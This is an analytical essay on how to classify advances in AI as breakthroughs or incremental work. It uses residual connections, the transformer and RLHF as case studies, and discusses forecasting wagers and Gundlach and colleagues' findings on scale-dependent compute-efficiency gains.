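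This looks like just the line that forecasters want, with exploration as engineering and transformation as breakthrough. Geraint Wiggins put Boden's account into mathematical form in 2006, in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, and the line became less secure. Wiggins started from a universe of all possible concepts and defined three sets of rules:

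- *R* determines which concepts belong to the space.
- *T* determines how the searcher gets from the concepts already found to new ones.
- *E* determines how valuable a concept is.

Exploration uses *T* to look for concepts that satisfy *R* and score highly on *E*. Transformation changes *R* or *T*. Those rules have to be written in some language, and all the rules that language can express form a space of their own. A searcher can explore that space too, using further rules that define which sets of rules are acceptable, how to produce new ones and how to rate them. So transforming one space is the same as exploring another, one level up.

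Suppose two researchers are each designing a network with ten layers. The first considers only recurrent layers, which process a text in order and carry a summary forward. If all such layers are alike, there is one possible design. The second allows each layer to be either a recurrent or an attention layer, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible designs, including one made only of attention layers. The first researcher would have to change the rules to reach that design, while the second would only have to test it as one of the candidates. The network is the same in both cases, so whether it took a transformation depends on how its inventor described the options beforehand.

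Wiggins's result still leaves some research harder than other research. With fifty layers, the second researcher has about a thousand trillion designs to search, while the first still has one. The second would have far more if any short program could be a layer. The difference that Boden described as one of kind becomes a difference in the size of the search and in whether partly right designs guide the searcher by scoring better than wrong ones. A forecaster would want to know both anyway, because money buys more search.

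A historian who already knows about the attention mechanism can always describe a space that contains it, and by that method every discovery counts as exploration. One could avoid this by considering only the space that researchers were searching at the time. That rule is reasonable, but researchers in the same field often search different spaces, and Wiggins's mathematics gives no basis for choosing among them.

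### Naming the branching point

People who say that AGI needs a "new paradigm" seldom say what it has to be new relative to. The blogger Scott Alexander took this up in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by arranging the landmarks on the way to current language models as a family tree:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: networks with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning
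- 2017: the transformer and the large language model
- 2022: RLHF and chatbots
- 2024: reasoning at length before answering

Current chatbots share a recent common ancestor, but the one they share with everything else descended from multi-layer networks is much older. Alexander asks which common ancestor AGI will share with language models. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning.

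Two well-known sceptics differ on where the path to AGI branches off from current AI. By Alexander's account, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from language models, which puts the branching point between 2010 and 2017. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Both can say that AGI needs a new paradigm, but Marcus might see a system that proved LeCun right as more of the old one. The phrase "new paradigm" therefore means almost nothing unless the speaker names a branching point. The choice of branching point also affects timeline estimates, because Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm from the age of the old one.

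Alexander's tree has faults too. The branches of a family tree do not rejoin, so it cannot show a merger such as AlphaGo or the one Marcus describes. Alexander also chose the landmarks by looking back from today's chatbots, whereas a historian of Go programs would have made tree search a major landmark. Naming a branching point on the tree makes a claim precise, but it does not establish that the distance between two landmarks reflects how hard the second was to reach.

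### The wager on the transformer

The AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet that depends on this sort of classification. It is called "Is Attention All You Need?", after the paper that introduced the transformer, and is due to resolve on January 1, 2027. Frankle bet that on that date, in most natural language processing tasks with benchmarks, "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" (quoted in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*). Rush bet against this.

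Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on such questions, soon asked what "Transformer-like" covers. One complained that the wager's website had no details and asked about mixtures of experts, in which parts of the network come in several versions and the model selects a few of them for each piece of text. Another trader reported asking Rush and being told that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are.

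Jamba, a hybrid model that AI21 released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. An attention layer compares each position in the text with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A Mamba layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at each position, which takes much less computation for long texts. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear used full attention in one of every four layers.

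All three hybrids are "Transformer-like" if the term means containing attention, but none are if it means consisting mainly of ordinary attention layers. Rush's answer about experts doesn't settle this, because it depends on every expert being a transformer, and a hybrid is only partly one. Other Manifold questions drew the line in different places. In *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, which resolved "no" at the end of 2024, a new paradigm could not contain any attention layers. *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* also requires the new model to be much better in some important way, but it accepts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components". It also accepts diffusion language models, which start from scrambled or blank text and refine many words at once, although the network inside them is usually a transformer.

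| | Mixture of experts | Hybrid with some attention | Diffusion language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frankle and Rush's wager** | Transformer-like, by Rush's reported answer | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| **New paradigm by the end of 2024** | Not new | Not new | Not new if it has attention layers |
| **Significant advancement by 2027** | Not new | New if the fusion is significant | New |

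Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is more detailed, listing the components that a transformer-like model must have, beginning with self-attention, and the permitted modifications. The list removes most of the ambiguity, but the classification still depends on how a model is described, because some alternatives to attention are a form of attention under another description.

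For each position, an attention layer computes a key, a value and a query. The current position's query and an earlier position's key determine the weight given to the earlier position's value. In the simplest version, called linear attention, that weight is the query times the key. Take two earlier positions with keys 1 and 2 and values 3 and 5, and a current query of 2. Looking back at each position and adding the weighted values gives 2 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 5 = 26. The layer could instead keep a running total of key times value, 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, and multiply it by the query at the end, which also gives 26. The first calculation is attention, and the second is a recurrent neural network (RNN), the older kind of design that the transformer displaced. *Transformers are RNNs*, a 2020 paper by Katharopoulos and colleagues, pointed out this equivalence. It does not hold exactly for ordinary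 attention, because the formula for the weights does not let the query be separated from the keys in this way.

Many of the layers that need less computation in hybrids, including those in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, derive from linear attention. Calling these models transformers throughout would not be a mathematical error, and neither would calling them mostly recurrent. One online commentator thought Frankle was very unlikely to lose, because "Transformer-like" could cover even a better architecture. On a similar question that opened in 2024 on the forecasting site Metaculus, nineteen forecasters gave a 98% chance that transformers will still lead. That figure could reflect confidence in the transformer, or confidence that people will keep using the word for whatever comes next.

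The wager also covers only changes in architecture. A Manifold trader who had bet against the transformer sold the position after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. That kind of work produced reasoning models while the wager was running. However large a conceptual advance they were, they did not help Rush, because a model can learn to reason without a new architecture.

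## Residual connections, the transformer and RLHF as test cases

Language models in 2026 still use descendants of three advances from the previous decade: residual connections (2015), the transformer (2017) and RLHF, which took its modern form in 2017 and reached the public with ChatGPT in 2022. One argument for dropping the word "breakthrough" is that all three looked incremental when they appeared. If so, people apply the label in hindsight, and forecasters can't use it. What people wrote at the time supports the premise for RLHF, supports it only partly for the transformer, and contradicts it for residual connections.

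### Residual connections

An ordinary layer takes in numbers *x* and produces new numbers *F(x)*. A residual connection adds the input back, so the output becomes *y* = *x* + *F(x)*, and the layer only has to learn the difference between its input and the desired output. If a number arrives as 5.0 and should leave as 5.1, the layer must learn to produce 0.1 rather than 5.1. If nothing needs to change, training can push the layer's weights towards zero.

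In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft wanted to fix a strange failure in which adding layers to a network made it less accurate. They trained "plain" networks, without the extra link, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. A plain network with 56 layers made more mistakes than one with 20, even on the pictures it had trained on. The usual explanation, overfitting, doesn't account for this, because an overfitted network does well on its training pictures and fails on new ones.

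In principle, a 56-layer network can do at least as well as a 20-layer one, because somebody could build it by hand by copying the 20 layers and having the other 36 pass on their input unchanged. But training did not find settings that good. Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that a stack of ordinary layers has trouble learning to leave its input unchanged. Residual connections make this easy.

They then tested this on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. These are the percentages of photographs for which the network's first guess was wrong:

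| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 27.94 | 28.54 |
| **With residual connections** | 27.88 | 25.03 |

The connections add no trainable parameters and almost no computation, so comparing networks with and without them isolates their effect. They made almost no difference to the final error at 18 layers, though the network learned faster. Someone who had tried them on a shallow network a few years earlier could easily have dismissed them.

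Kaiming He and colleagues could not fully explain the failure they had fixed. Training a plain network for three times as long did not help. The plain networks also did not have the classic problem of deep networks, in which correction signals fade on their way back through the layers. The researchers guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly and left the reason for later work.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997, already added new information to its memory instead of overwriting what was there. Learned gates, with values between 0 and 1, control how much it adds. *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) used the same method between the layers of a deep network. A highway layer outputs *T* × *H(x)* + (1 − *T*) × *x*, where *H(x)* is what an ordinary layer would produce and *T* is a gate. If *x* is 5, *H(x)* is 7 and *T* is 0.25,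 the layer outputs 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.5. Srivastava and colleagues could train networks with hundreds of layers this way, and they published in May 2015, seven months before He and colleagues.

Unlike highway networks, the residual networks of He and colleagues had no gates on their shortcuts. The inventors of highway networks had considered "hard-wired shortcut connections" but saw a possible advantage in gates. In a longer paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), they showed that a trained network used different layers for different pictures, which fixed shortcuts do not allow. He and colleagues thought it better that the shortcut could never close. They described highway networks as concurrent work and pointed out that nobody had shown such networks gaining accuracy from extreme depth, such as more than a hundred layers. On CIFAR-10, the best highway network in their comparison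 had 19 layers and an error of 7.54%, while a residual network with 110 layers and fewer parameters reached 6.43%. A residual network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty but had a higher error, 7.93%, probably because it overfitted.

Residual networks gained recognition quickly. In December 2015, a combination of six of them won the ImageNet classification contest. The right class was missing from its top five guesses for 3.57% of the test photographs, compared with 6.66% for one of the leading entries of 2014. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) later presented the paper with slides headed "Revolution of Depth", which listed first places in all five main tracks of ImageNet and a sister contest, COCO. In announcing the win, Microsoft quoted Jian Sun, one of the inventors, calling what the team had learned "so powerful and generic" that it could improve many other vision tasks.

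Inventors and their employers tend to make such claims. But "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also won the best paper award at CVPR, the leading conference on computer vision, in June 2016, about six months after it appeared. That is hard to reconcile with the view that residual connections looked incremental, although the judges had already seen the contest results. A reader who knew about highway networks and saw only the equation might well have called it a simplification.

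Residual connections probably count as an insight under Armstrong and colleagues' definition. Tripling the training time had not helped, and Srivastava and colleagues had called training very deep networks an open problem. The insight was small, though, and Srivastava and colleagues had already reached most of it.

The definitions based on design disagree about residual connections. They fit Henderson and Clark's definition of architectural innovation almost perfectly, because they leave every layer unchanged and add only a link. Arthur's definition considers a technology's purpose and principle. Here the purpose was to train very deep networks, and the principle was to carry the input forward by addition. Highway networks already had both, so by his definition the residual connection improved on them, much as Watt's engine improved on Newcomen's. Arthur expected such classifications to be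 disputed, and Kaiming He and colleagues could reply that their principle was to learn corrections, which a highway layer stops doing when its gate shuts off the shortcut.

Residual connections changed the field's concepts only modestly. People could now think of a deep network as making a series of small corrections to a running total, instead of describing the image anew at each layer. This added a concept, in Thagard's terms, but researchers did not have to discard any, so it was not a revolution in Kuhn's sense. The effect was still very large. Vaswani and colleagues put a residual connection around every main component of the transformer, and these connections have stayed in use longer than most other techniques that were popular in 2015.

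The counterfactual definition, which counts an advance as a breakthrough if more resources would have saved little time, gives an odd result for residual connections. Researchers could only notice that networks got worse as layers were added once deep networks started to learn at all. That took better starting weights and a method, published in early 2015, for rescaling the numbers between layers. Two groups had a remedy within the year, so extra money in 2015 could have saved a few months at most. The definition therefore makes residual connections a breakthrough because they came so easily, which is surely not what Byrnes had in mind. The result is more sensible if we suppose the money arrived ten years earlier. The chips and the rescaling method might then have come sooner and brought residual connections with them, in which case residual connections probably wouldn't count as a breakthrough.

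Developers have started to modify the residual connection. In 2024, researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, in which the network keeps several running totals and learns how to mix them. DeepSeek published a more stable version at the end of 2025. Both versions still add each layer's output to what came before.

### The transformer

An attention layer lets every word in a text collect information from the others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave this formula for it:

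Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

When the network processes "herself" in the sentence "Maria hurt herself", it compares that word's query, say (2, 0, 1, 1), with a key by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. For Maria's key, (2, 3, 1, 1), this gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 6. Each key has four entries, so the network divides every score by √4 = 2 before it applies softmax.

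| Word | Key | Match | Match ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maria** | (2, 3, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 4 |
| **hurt** | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| **herself** | (1, 2, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | 2 |

The output for "herself" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.67 × 4 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.24 × 2, or about 3.2. Most of it comes from "Maria". In a real network, training determines the queries, keys and values, and each value is a long list of numbers. The division keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without it, long keys would produce scores so large that nearly all the weight would go to one word, leaving training with almost no signal about how to adjust the rest.

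Attention was about three years old when the transformer appeared in 2017. In the translation systems of 2014, one recurrent network compressed the sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another wrote the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, and let the system search the original sentence for the relevant parts as it wrote each word. Attention soon became standard, nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues cite an exception, a 2016 model by Parikh and colleagues that used attention without recurrence for a simpler task, judging how one sentence bears on another. Other researchers had used self-attention, which relates the words of a text to each other, for reading comprehension and summaries. Others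 had replaced recurrence in translation with convolution, which combines neighbouring words.

Vaswani and colleagues removed both recurrence and convolution. They kept the split between a part that reads and a part that writes, and borrowed residual connections and layer normalisation, a method of rescaling. They added the division by √*d* and ran eight smaller attention calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer. They also had to encode each word's position, because the weighted sum is the same in any order, so "Maria" would otherwise contribute equally to "herself" from either end of the sentence. None of these additions seems to explain the model's performance by itself. A single head scored somewhat worse than eight, and a different way of encoding positions worked equally well.

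The transformer's gain came mostly from removing recurrence. A recurrent layer has to process a 50-word sentence one word at a time, whereas an attention layer can process all the words at once, which suits modern chips. Attention also needs less arithmetic for sentences of ordinary length. With *n* words and *w* numbers to represent each, attention takes roughly *n*² × *w* operations and recurrence roughly *n* × *w*². For 50 words and 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million against 13 million. When *n* exceeds *w*, attention needs more arithmetic than recurrence, which helps to explain why recurrent layers have returned in hybrid models.

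The main test was translation from English into German. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale up to 100:

| System | BLEU | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Best earlier single model** | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| **Best earlier combination of models** | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| **Transformer, base** | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| **Transformer, big** | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

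The base model beat the best earlier ensemble with about a twenty-third of the computation. The English-to-French results were less clear. The base model scored 38.1, below every earlier system in the comparison. Vaswani and colleagues report both 41.8 and 41.0 for the big model, and only the higher figure beats the best earlier ensemble's 41.29. A separate four-layer transformer parsed English sentences well with hardly any tuning for that task, which was early evidence that the design was useful beyond translation.

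The machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) accepted the transformer paper, "Attention Is All You Need", in 2017 and published its three reviews. One reviewer found the approach "quite strikingly different" and reported that many people were already trying to reproduce the results. The same reviewer did not think any of the underlying techniques were strikingly novel, but considered the combination, and the details needed to make it work, a major achievement. Another reviewer called the architecture "entirely novel" and mostly wanted clearer definitions. The third review was positive and brief. The first reviewer correctly expected the paper to affect language processing almost instantly, but none of the three suggested that the architecture would spread through most of AI.

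A footnote to "Attention Is All You Need" lists who did what, which makes it unusually easy to separate grind from insight. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention. Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and a way of representing positions. Niki Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants", while Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on the software. If self-attention was the insight, much grind followed it, and the first reviewer thought that the details mattered. The footnote also suggests that the team did not know at the start which arrangement would work. That would make the project closer to Vincenti's radical design than to normal design.

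Arthur's test classifies the transformer more clearly than it did residual connections. Earlier translation systems had used recurrence or convolution to carry information from word to word, with attention as a supplement. The transformer relied on direct comparison between words, which Parikh and colleagues had already used for another purpose. Relying on direct comparison was therefore a new principle for translation, even though every part of the transformer had a precedent. Henderson and Clark's table is less helpful, because the transformer removed a core component and also changed how the others fit together, which puts it somewhere between architectural and radical.

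On Thagard's scale, the transformer moved attention to a new place in the hierarchy. Attention had been a part added to recurrent networks, and the transformer was a kind of network made mainly of it. It is debatable whether this was also a small revolution in Kuhn's sense. Within a few years, most language researchers had stopped building recurrent models and lost interest in many of the problems that went with them, so specialists in those models lost much of their paradigm. But the old and new designs do not contradict each other, and engineers now combine them in the same system.

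The transformer is the clearest breakthrough of the three, judged by the size of its effect. Its advantage over LSTMs seems to grow with compute, so the 2017 translation scores only partly showed its importance.

The counterfactual verdict depends on Sholto Douglas's suggestion that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, in mid-2015. Attention had been around since the previous September and highway networks had just appeared, but residual connections, layer normalisation and Parikh's model did not exist yet. An inventor in 2015 would have had to use gates and an older rescaling method, which might have been good enough. All the main parts were in print by the summer of 2016, but nobody put them together for about another year. A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain that last year, since the base model trained in twelve hours on eight of them, though all the discarded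 variants took more computing time. Extra researchers might have helped if one of them had been willing to try leaving out recurrence, which everybody considered essential.

Current models keep attention and the residual connections from the 2017 transformer but have changed almost every other part. GPT-style models dropped the encoder, the separate part that read the input, early on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists several other changes that are now standard. Models encode positions by rotating the queries and keys, and use a different formula, SwiGLU, in the layers between the attention layers. They also use a simpler kind of normalisation and apply it before each component instead of after the addition, so that the running total passes through without being normalised. Many large models are also mixtures of experts or hybrids.

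### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write a program that scores them. RLHF turns such judgements into something a model can train on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, out of GPT-3:

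1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them. There were about 13,000 prompts at this stage.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. The first model then answered 31,000 prompts without human help and trained to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

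The reward model scores each answer. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). With scores of 2 and 1, this is 0.73. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice. If the rater preferred the first answer, the loss is 0.31. If the rater preferred the second, it is 1.31, and training raises the second score relative to the first. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. They took the formula from a 1952 statistical model.

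A model that only pursued a high score would drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. In the third step, Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, and had the model maximise the average of

*r* − *β* log(*p* / *p*₀)

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, *p*₀ is the probability that the model from the first step would have given it, and *β* sets how much drift costs. Suppose *β* is 0.2 and an answer scores 3, but the model has become 100 times as likely to give it. The penalty is 0.2 × log 100, or about 0.92, which leaves 2.08. An answer that scores 2.5 and has not changed in probability is then worth more. A further term rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, because it had otherwise become worse at some standard benchmarks.

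Little of this was new in 2022, or even in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of one- or two-second clips and choose the one in which a simulated robot or a player of an Atari game was doing better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. They acknowledged "a long line of work" on learning from human ratings and rankings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. The older experiments used much simpler tasks, in which the simulated system could move in at most four ways. Christiano and colleagues said their key contribution was scaling the method up to deep networks and complex behaviour.

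Researchers at OpenAI then applied RLHF to text, publishing work in 2019 and 2020 on adjusting the style of a passage and on summarising. Ouyang and colleagues later described InstructGPT as a direct application of RLHF to a broad range of language tasks, but the results were remarkable. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. Other raters, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. The raters judged how well an answer served the person who asked, so the smaller model did not necessarily have as much knowledge as GPT-3.

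Of the three cases, RLHF best fits the story of an advance that looked incremental. NIPS 2017 also accepted Christiano and colleagues' paper, but two of its three reviewers were unimpressed. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier work, "without any major difficulties". Another found the contributions "rather incremental" and hesitated to accept the paper if the main advance was just to use a neural network on harder tasks. The third thought the paper addressed an important problem and would get a lot of attention.

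In January 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters that it was "nothing revolutionary" but "well put together" (Carpenter, 2023, *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'*). He insisted that he was correcting the public's perception, not criticizing OpenAI. LeCun worked for a competitor and was talking about ChatGPT as a whole, but Carpenter reported that AI researchers generally agreed with him, and The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had been fine-tuning models on human feedback before ChatGPT. LeCun called ChatGPT unrevolutionary even though he had seen its effect on the public, so he was plainly judging its techniques. Someone who called it a breakthrough because of how many people used it would not have been contradicting him.

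RLHF was mostly grind from 2017 onwards by Armstrong and colleagues' definition. The reviewer who saw no major difficulties was using nearly the same test. Whatever insight RLHF required came earlier, when people realised that a system could learn a reward from comparisons and then optimise for it. But in 2017 few people could have justifiably expected hard work on this method to produce a useful general assistant, so whether RLHF counts as grind also depends on whether the goal was to train a backflip or to build ChatGPT.

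Arthur's definition has the same weakness. Christiano and colleagues used the same principle as Akrour and colleagues, and had the same purpose if one describes it as teaching a machine from people's preferences. InstructGPT applied that principle to making a language model follow instructions in general. That purpose looks new when described so narrowly, but not when described as making a model's text suit its readers, which the earlier work on summaries had already done. In Henderson and Clark's terms, replacing a reward written by a programmer with one learned by a network is a modular innovation, like the digital telephone dial, and it was done before 2017.

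RLHF's conceptual novelty was small as well. For reinforcement learning researchers, it mostly added the idea that a reward can come from comparisons even in complex tasks. The chatbots of 2022 may have changed more, because they led many people to think of a language model as something that answers rather than something that continues a text. The product contributed as much to that change as the algorithm did. In Astral Codex Ten's family tree, Alexander also mixes algorithms and products, dating the transformer by its paper but RLHF by the arrival of chatbots.

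RLHF's effect became large only after about five years, and it is hard to separate from that of GPT-3, which provided most of the ability that RLHF brought out. After Christiano and colleagues published, RLHF still needed a strong language model, contractors and a reason to combine them, all of which a company can buy or hire. More money in 2017 would probably have brought InstructGPT forward by a year or more, so RLHF was not a breakthrough by the counterfactual standard.

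Developers have since replaced parts of RLHF or given it a smaller role. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed how to train a model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and many developers adopted this. Others let an AI system make some of the comparisons, guided by written principles. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, on mathematics and code problems with checkable answers, but still relied on learned preferences for open-ended questions.

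### Comparing the verdicts

Early recognition depended more on results than on ideas. Residual connections received prizes after winning a contest, though a similar idea with gates had been published months earlier. The transformer's reviewers could see a record score. Christiano and colleagues also had good results, but on games and simulated robots, from which few people could have predicted a chatbot. All three cases are famous successes, so they cannot show how many modest-looking papers from those years went on to have little influence.

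Suppose someone in 2014 had predicted that building a machine able to answer almost any question in fluent prose would require a conceptual breakthrough. The prediction was right if breakthroughs are judged by their effect, since residual connections, the transformer and RLHF all qualify. If the test is instead whether more money would have made a difference, RLHF does not qualify and the other two are doubtful.

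| Definition | Residual connections | Transformer | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grind or insight** | A small insight, most of it already in highway networks | An insight, then much grind | Mostly grind from 2017 onwards |
| **New design or principle** | A new link, but probably not a new principle | A new principle for translation | Depends on how narrowly one describes the purpose |
| **Change in concepts** | A new concept, no revolution | A reorganised hierarchy, perhaps a small revolution | A new rule, and perhaps more after 2022 |
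| **Large effect** | Yes, within months | Yes, and it kept growing | Yes, after about five years |
| **More resources would have saved little time** | Yes if they came in 2015, probably not if they came much earlier | Disputed | Probably not |
| **Looked incremental at the time** | No | In its parts, but not as a whole | Yes, to two of three reviewers |

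## Why a modest change can prove decisive at larger scale

Residual connections barely improved an 18-layer network but clearly improved a 34-layer one. The transformer may be a much larger example of an advance that matters more at scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about eight times as efficient as the older LSTM in small tests, and hundreds of times as efficient at the scale of 2023.

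### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older method's performance. If the old method needs 10¹⁸ operations to reach some level and the new one needs 10¹⁷, the gain is 10. A "method" is everything about training except the amount of compute, including the architecture and the balance between a larger network and more data. Earlier studies mostly treated the gain as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*) operations to perform as well as the old method does with *C*. An improvement is scale-dependent if *f*(*C*) changes with *C*.

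They measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. Some loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The remainder usually falls as a power of compute. Suppose this reducible loss is *A* · *C*^(−*a*) for the old method and *B* · *C*^(−*b*) for the new one. The two methods perform equally well when

*B* · (*C* / *f*(*C*))^(−*b*) = *A* · *C*^(−*a*)

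and solving for the gain gives

*f*(*C*) = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*b*) · *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If the exponents *a* and *b* are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger, the gain grows with scale as long as both power laws hold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a*/*b* is 0.8 and the gain is 2 at 10¹⁶ operations. The gain then grows as *C*^0.2, so at 10²⁴ operations, with 10⁸ times as much compute, it is 2 × 10^1.6, or about 80. The table compares this method with one whose gain is always 2, and with one that has the better exponent but starts out worse than the old method.

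| Old method's compute | Constant gain | Gain that starts at 2 | Gain that starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10¹⁶** | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **10¹⁸** | 2 | 5 | 1.3 |
| **10²⁰** | 2 | 13 | 3.2 |
| **10²⁴** | 2 | 80 | 20 |

At 10¹⁶ operations, nobody could tell the first two methods apart, and most people would discard the third because it needs twice the old method's compute at that scale.

### What the experiments found

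Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and others that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and undid its improvements one at a time. Most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Applying normalisation before each component instead of after it gave a factor of 1.87, encoding positions by rotation gave 1.44, and the SwiGLU formula gave 1.17. The schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) made a difference of under 5%. Even after allowing for better data and other untested changes, they put the total gain at small scale at a factor of about 76.

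They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and compared how fast the loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, a ratio of 0.72. By the formula above, the gain grows as *C*^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute goes up tenfold.

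A "retro" transformer, with four components restored to roughly their 2017 form, had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. This suggests that transformers already had the steeper slope in 2017, and that later refinements somewhat reduced the compute needed to train them at every size.

The second scale-dependent improvement was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between network size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger networks and relatively little on more data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the later rule was correct and calculated how much compute was wasted by following the earlier one. Their formula gives an efficiency gain of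 about 1.01 times at 10¹⁹ operations, 1.8 times at 10²¹ and 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for 2023. The mistake was hard to notice in the range Kaplan's group had tested because the two rules were almost equally good there.

Extrapolating to 2023, they arrived at a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| **From the LSTM to a transformer that follows the 2020 rule** | 352 | 72% |
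| **Better balance of data and model size** | 3.7 | 16% |
| **Everything else they counted** | 2.6 | 12% |

Two changes account for 88% of the progress, with shares calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations would have gained a factor of about 20 from all the changes combined.

### Overlapping gains and moving baselines

Multiplying the separate gains overstates their combined effect. For the four changes that distinguish the modern transformer from the retro one, the product was 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the full step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

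Gundlach and colleagues offer the analogy of a modern car with the engine of a 1908 Model T. It might run worse than the Model T, because nothing else in the car suits that engine. The swap would then exaggerate how much engines have improved, and the same would happen with any other part. This is plausible, though the size of the shortfall is unclear. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many sizes, but a comparison of individual training runs gave 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

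The rate of progress also depends on which method is the baseline. In a hypothetical series of modern transformers with mixtures of experts, each model is trained with more compute than the last but is otherwise the same. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixtures of experts give a constant twofold gain over ordinary transformers. The series therefore shows no algorithmic progress relative to ordinary transformers, but its gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year.

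This complicates one of the most common arguments for short timelines, that algorithms have improved steadily for a decade through many small pieces of engineering and will keep improving that way. Some of that improvement may come from a single change, the 2017 transformer, which became more valuable each time budgets grew. But the transformer isn't clearly a conceptual breakthrough either, since most of its measured advantage appeared only when companies paid for larger training runs. The idea and the spending multiplied each other's effects, so the gain can't be divided into a share for each.

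### How far the numbers can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, whereas leading models have many billions. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho took the results as real support for scale-dependence. But Ho called the extrapolation heroic because it covered about five orders of magnitude, and warned against relying on one paper.

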